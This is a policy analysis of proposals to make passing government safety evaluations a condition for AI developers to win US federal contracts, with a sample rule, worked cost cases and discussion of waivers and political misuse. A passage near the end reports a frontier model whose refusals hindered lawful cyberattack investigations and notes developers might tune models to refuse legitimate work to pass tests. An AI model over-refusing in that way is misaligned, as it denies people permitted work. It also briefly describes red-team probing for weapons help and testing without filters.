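Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed the rule in a letter from its president, Brad Carson. To hold federal contracts, a developer would have to complete an evaluation before releasing a model and receive "a greenlight for release". CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop the tests, which would cover hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

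The rule would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Companies would have to include their affiliates in these totals, so they could not avoid the rule by splitting up. Carson preferred to define coverage by developer because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software and computing power around it.

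The letter leaves the hardest choice open. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, says both that the government would withhold contracts from models that fail and that companies would have to pass to be eligible. Carson also did not discuss waivers or retests.

Trump did not adopt the idea. He postponed an order he had planned to sign on 21 May, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and the June version made the review voluntary. In August the group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published a fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which relies on binding standards, government examiners and penalties and does not mention contract eligibility. The change is sensible if Congress is willing to regulate, because penalties also reach developers that sell nothing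 to the government.

The security think tank CNAS (2023) recommended that government contracts require AI and cloud companies to adopt risk assessments, internal audits and strong cybersecurity for frontier models.

OpenAI has proposed a narrower version. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls on agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless they have had a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models "in sensitive government contexts". The systems would have to be evaluated but would not have to pass. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, so a developer with terrible results could remain eligible. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. Khan (2026) describes both proposals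 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's plan.

Several bills in Congress would attach conditions to federal AI purchases or contracts. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed that neither chamber had passed any of these by 3 August:

| Bill | Condition |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Agencies may not buy AI that can generate child sexual abuse material |
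| FAIR Act | Agencies may not buy language models that developers built without following "unbiased AI principles" |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Agencies may not buy or use AI from foreign adversaries |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Frontier AI contractors must report certain incidents to the Pentagon and Congress |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | NIST writes standards for how agencies and contractors use AI |

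Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act is the closest model for a safety eligibility rule, because it combines a purchasing ban with government tests of what a model can do. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced it in July. According to PolicyRisk (2026), agencies would regularly review the models they use, and vendors would get a chance to fix problems. Tests on the subject Warner chose are easier to mark than weapons tests, because almost everyone agrees on what counts as failure.

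Other bills would regulate developers directly. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Steptoe's summary lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September.

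In October, a bipartisan Senate bill proposed reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, but only voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### A sample rule

The sample below combines parts of these proposals. Its time limits are illustrative.

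| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing power for AI training in the past year, whichever company sells its models to the government |
| What it requires | Tests for hacking and weapons capabilities before release, protection for every copy of the model weights, and an outside security audit |
| What counts as evidence | A CAISI certificate for a named version of the model, and the auditor's report |
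| Who assesses | CAISI tests the models, and an approved auditor checks security |
| How often | Before each major release, after any change on a published list, and once a year for security |
| If a model fails | Agencies may not buy it until it passes |
| If the developer releases it anyway | Agencies stop buying all the developer's models for a year |
| Who may grant a waiver | An agency head, for one contract and up to six months, with published reasons |

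The rule would probably need authority from Congress, because it covers models the government isn't buying and imposes a fixed year of exclusion.

The spending threshold determines which companies face the rule. The sample rule would cover a developer that spends $200 million a year on AI, half of it on computing power for training. The FRONTIER Act would not treat that developer as "large," because its spending over three years would total $600 million, below the bill's $1 billion threshold. The sample rule's lower threshold covers a company earlier, when it may have a capable model but little revenue. In its August plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation added a second test, a training run of at least 10²⁶ calculations, but admitted that developers may eventually match today's frontier models with less computing power. A spending threshold has a similar weakness because AI keeps getting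 cheaper to build, so officials would need to review either threshold often.

The pass mark is harder to write, because failing a model just for being good at hacking would exclude the models that military buyers most want. CAISI could instead judge whether the safeguards match the danger. First, its experts would spend a fixed number of hours trying to get weapons help from the product as customers receive it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk provides a useful baseline, because it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". Then they would test the model without its filters. If that version gave dangerous help, the developer would need stronger protection for the weights.

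OpenAI wants evaluators to judge the system as deployed instead of the model in isolation, which would leave out the test without filters.

Khan warns that loss of control and self-improving AI have no accepted measurements, and that even the tests for hacking and weapons lack agreed methods. For risks that nobody can yet measure well, the rule could require developers to test and report the results, but not set a pass mark.

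Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to rely partly on certified private assessors. Private assessors help when there are too many companies for the government to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. She suggests government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent. That seems right for weapons tests, which may use classified data, but a private firm can more easily audit a company's security.

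CAISI would need much more money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts its annual budget at $10 million in mid-2025 and proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs. If five developers each released four major models a year, CAISI would have to run 20 evaluations. The mid-2025 budget would allow $500,000 for each, with nothing left for other work.

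OpenAI proposes letting a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses a deadline. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The sample rule could give CAISI 30 days and one 15-day extension. After that, the developer could release the model, and agencies could buy it provisionally until CAISI delivered its result. Delays at CAISI then couldn't hold back a model indefinitely, and developers would gain little from overloading the office.

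The reviewers also need to be independent of the government's disputes with suppliers. Carson suggested that officials step aside when their agency is suing a developer or arguing with it over a contract. Under that rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Claude in 2026. CAISI might also have had to step aside if its parent, the Commerce Department, had been in a similar dispute, so the rule should name a substitute, such as one of the national laboratories.

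### One developer, two failed tests

Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year, including $60 million from federal customers, one of which is the department that wants a chatbot for 10,000 employees. As in the earlier examples, the developer keeps half of any additional revenue as profit, and a new model raises its monthly revenue by 5%. Its federal business therefore earns it $30 million a year in profit, and each month of delay to a new model costs it $25 million in profit.

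In January the developer submits a model. CAISI's experts get the chatbot to explain a step in making a dangerous pathogen, and they cannot find that step in public sources, so CAISI refuses the certificate. The developer needs a month to retrain the model and improve its filters. Waiting costs $25 million, but releasing the model first would lose the developer $30 million in federal profit over the year, so it waits. The model passes in the second round. The public gets a safer model, and the department buys the chatbot.

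During the contract, the developer corrects how the chatbot formats dates. This change does not require a new test. The developer then lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. A customer could use this feature to remove the model's refusals, so CAISI tests the model again. The FRONTIER Act treats a new fine-tuning feature as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment, and gives officials 180 days to write detailed criteria.

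In September the developer submits a more capable model, which fails because of a problem that will take two months to fix. Waiting would cost $50 million. Unless indirect benefits, such as sales to defense contractors, are worth at least another $20 million, the developer releases the model to the public and gives up its federal customers for a year. The rule worked for the earlier problem, which was quick to fix, but not for this one.

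The department must now replace a chatbot that its employees use every day. Its head grants a six-month waiver to allow time for the move, which is reasonable for one department. But if every agency does the same, exclusion costs the developer only $15 million. A developer that expected those waivers would not have waited even one month in January.

A rule that excluded only the failed model would be even weaker. In January, the developer could have released that model to the public, kept selling its older ones to agencies, and lost at most $2.5 million in federal profit during the month it needed for the fix. A rule meant to influence public releases would therefore have to exclude the whole company, which is harder to defend in court and more disruptive for agencies.

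### A bar, extra points or faster approval?

The government could offer a milder reward than the sample rule, which bars a developer from competing.

An agency could give extra points for safety when it compares bids. Suppose it awards up to 60 points for quality, 30 for price and 10 for safety. A careful developer that scores 50, 22 and 10, for a total of 82, would beat a cheaper rival that scores 52, 27 and 2, for a total of 81. If safety were worth only 5 points and both safety scores were halved, the careful developer would lose by 77 to 80.

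Awarding points for safety keeps every supplier in the competition and lets an agency reward a developer for exceeding the minimum. Points are also useful while tests are immature, because a slightly wrong score rarely decides a contract by itself. But an official who prefers a particular product can give safety very little weight, so a developer can't count on the reward when it plans next year's testing.

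Faster approval would suit companies that want to sell new products quickly. GSA could add a certified model to its catalogue ahead of others, or an agency could accept CAISI's results instead of repeating the tests. If that brought all $60 million of the example developer's annual federal sales forward by three months, the developer would gain $15 million in earlier revenue and $7.5 million in profit. That might cover the cost of some testing, but not of a one-month delay. The reward would shrink if the government sped up approval for everybody, as it is trying to do.

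The best starting point is probably a mix of exclusions and points. Agencies could bar developers that refuse testing, lie about the results or fail basic security checks, since officials can judge those failures fairly clearly. They could award points for the quality of a developer's safety work until CAISI has a pass mark that outside experts accept. This mix would put less pressure on a developer with a dangerous but profitable model, so it should not be mistaken for a release requirement.

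### Order, regulation or statute?

A president could start the rule quickly, but only Congress could make it last.

| Instrument | How long it might take | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | About a month if it includes the clause, or more than a year if each agency writes its own | A new order |
| Procurement regulation | About seven months for a deviation like GSA's, or well over a year for formal rulemaking | A new rule, or a deviation that agencies use before rulemaking finishes |
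| Statute | No fixed time for passage, then at least several months for detailed rules | A new statute |

The time estimates for executive orders are based on Trump's diversity order of March 2026, which included a finished clause, and his AI neutrality order, which left the drafting to others. A president who wants a safety condition soon should include its full text in the order.

A regulation suits details such as exceptions and retests because companies can comment on drafts before the rule becomes final. But a later administration could drop it through a class deviation without waiting for formal rulemaking.

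Carson urged Trump to work with Congress because the next administration could easily reverse an executive order. A statute would still take time to carry out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main regulations would be due 180 days after enactment and the first audits after a year. The annual defense authorization act is a promising vehicle for a Pentagon version, since Congress has already used it to order security standards for AI suppliers.

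The statutory regime proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is long enough for a developer to build a testing team, and the deadline would force Congress to reconsider tests that may be obsolete by then.

### Would the rule cost the government bidders or capability?

Khan calls procurement one of the more enforceable tools in OpenAI's plan because the government already controls it, but warns that the ban could produce a "short list of incumbents". If four developers compete and one fails to qualify, agencies lose a quarter of their choices and perhaps the best model for a particular job.

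If the bar applied only to new orders, agencies could keep using the older model while the developer fixed the new one. They could also avoid depending on one supplier, as the Pentagon has tried to do. These steps would reduce the disruption, but agencies would still lose the new model's capabilities. If only one model can find a serious flaw in a military network, a commander may reasonably want it even without a safety certificate.

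In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators warned that a "black-box" federal process could make American models seem unreliable and push companies and governments towards Chinese ones. They were criticising the administration's handling of model releases, not a contract rule, and a published standard with fixed deadlines would answer much of the complaint. But it would not stop a developer from making its model refuse legitimate work in order to pass. The senators mentioned a frontier model whose refusals hindered investigations of cyberattacks. CAISI should therefore also test whether a model still helps with lawful security work, and lower its score if it does not.

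### What about small companies and open models?

A $100 million threshold exempts nearly all startups. Carson cites this as an advantage, but Khan points out that audits and tests can still act as a "tollbooth" when a growing company reaches the frontier. A first evaluation costing a few million dollars is a minor expense for OpenAI but a significant one for a company with no profits. The government could pay for that evaluation, as it paid for the first airbags in its cars.

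Open models are a harder case because users can remove their filters. CAISI would have to judge the unfiltered version, so an open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passed. Its developer could fairly complain that the rule favoured closed companies. But the difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk, because an open model's developer can't recall the copies if a problem emerges, whereas a problem in a closed model can be fixed for every user.

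The rule also needs to say who submits an open model for testing when its developer has no federal business. The company that sells the model to an agency could submit it, since CAISI can download the weights. The agency would learn what the model can do, but the test would come too late to influence the model's public release.

### Would agencies waive the rule when they needed a product?

Officials who need a model would probably buy it even if its developer were ineligible. The need is immediate, while the benefits of refusing are uncertain and mostly go to people outside the agency. The NSA, for example, used Mythos during the attempted ban on Anthropic.

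A rule with no waivers would not solve this, because in an emergency officials would look for a way around it or ask Congress to repeal it. It is better to allow waivers but make them difficult to request. The rule could require the agency head to sign each one personally, name the failed test, and explain why no certified model would do. Carson wants GAO to have authority to audit the review process, and those audits could also cover waivers.

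The worked case also suggests limiting total waivers. If they covered no more than a tenth of a developer's previous federal sales, exclusion would still cost the example developer $27 million, enough to justify a one-month delay. An agency with an urgent need could still get its model, but the developer could not expect to keep most of its federal business through waivers. Congress would have to set the limit, because the Pentagon's monthly board can waive requirements that exist only in policy.

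### Could a later administration use the rule for its own ends?

The most serious objection is that once agencies need a certificate to buy a model, whoever controls the certificate can punish a developer for almost anything. Officials could delay tests for a company they disliked, or redefine "safety" to include political neutrality or a willingness to accept any lawful military use. The FAIR Act shows that some members of Congress already want a purchasing ban for a different purpose, and M-26-04 shows how easily standard contract terms can impose one.

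Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that standards never fall below a level the regulator has already set. This would stop a later administration from quietly weakening the tests, but not from adding bad ones. The group would also let the regulator add new kinds of risk. If an administration added a vague category such as "ideological harm", the rule against lowering standards could make it difficult to remove.

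Congress could limit the damage by listing the covered risks in the statute and requiring a new law to add any others. It could also bar officials from considering a developer's public statements or usage restrictions, and give any developer that failed written reasons and a quick hearing in court. Carson's proposal for a public catalogue of methods and findings would also help, because outsiders could see whether CAISI had treated two similar models differently.

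These protections make the rule slower to update when a new danger appears. They also depend on courts and auditors, who may act months after a developer has lost its customers. A government determined to punish a supplier can do so without a safety rule, as Anthropic's exclusion showed. But a certificate requirement would give officials a more respectable reason to exclude a developer, and the developer would find it harder to prove that a failed test was a pretext.
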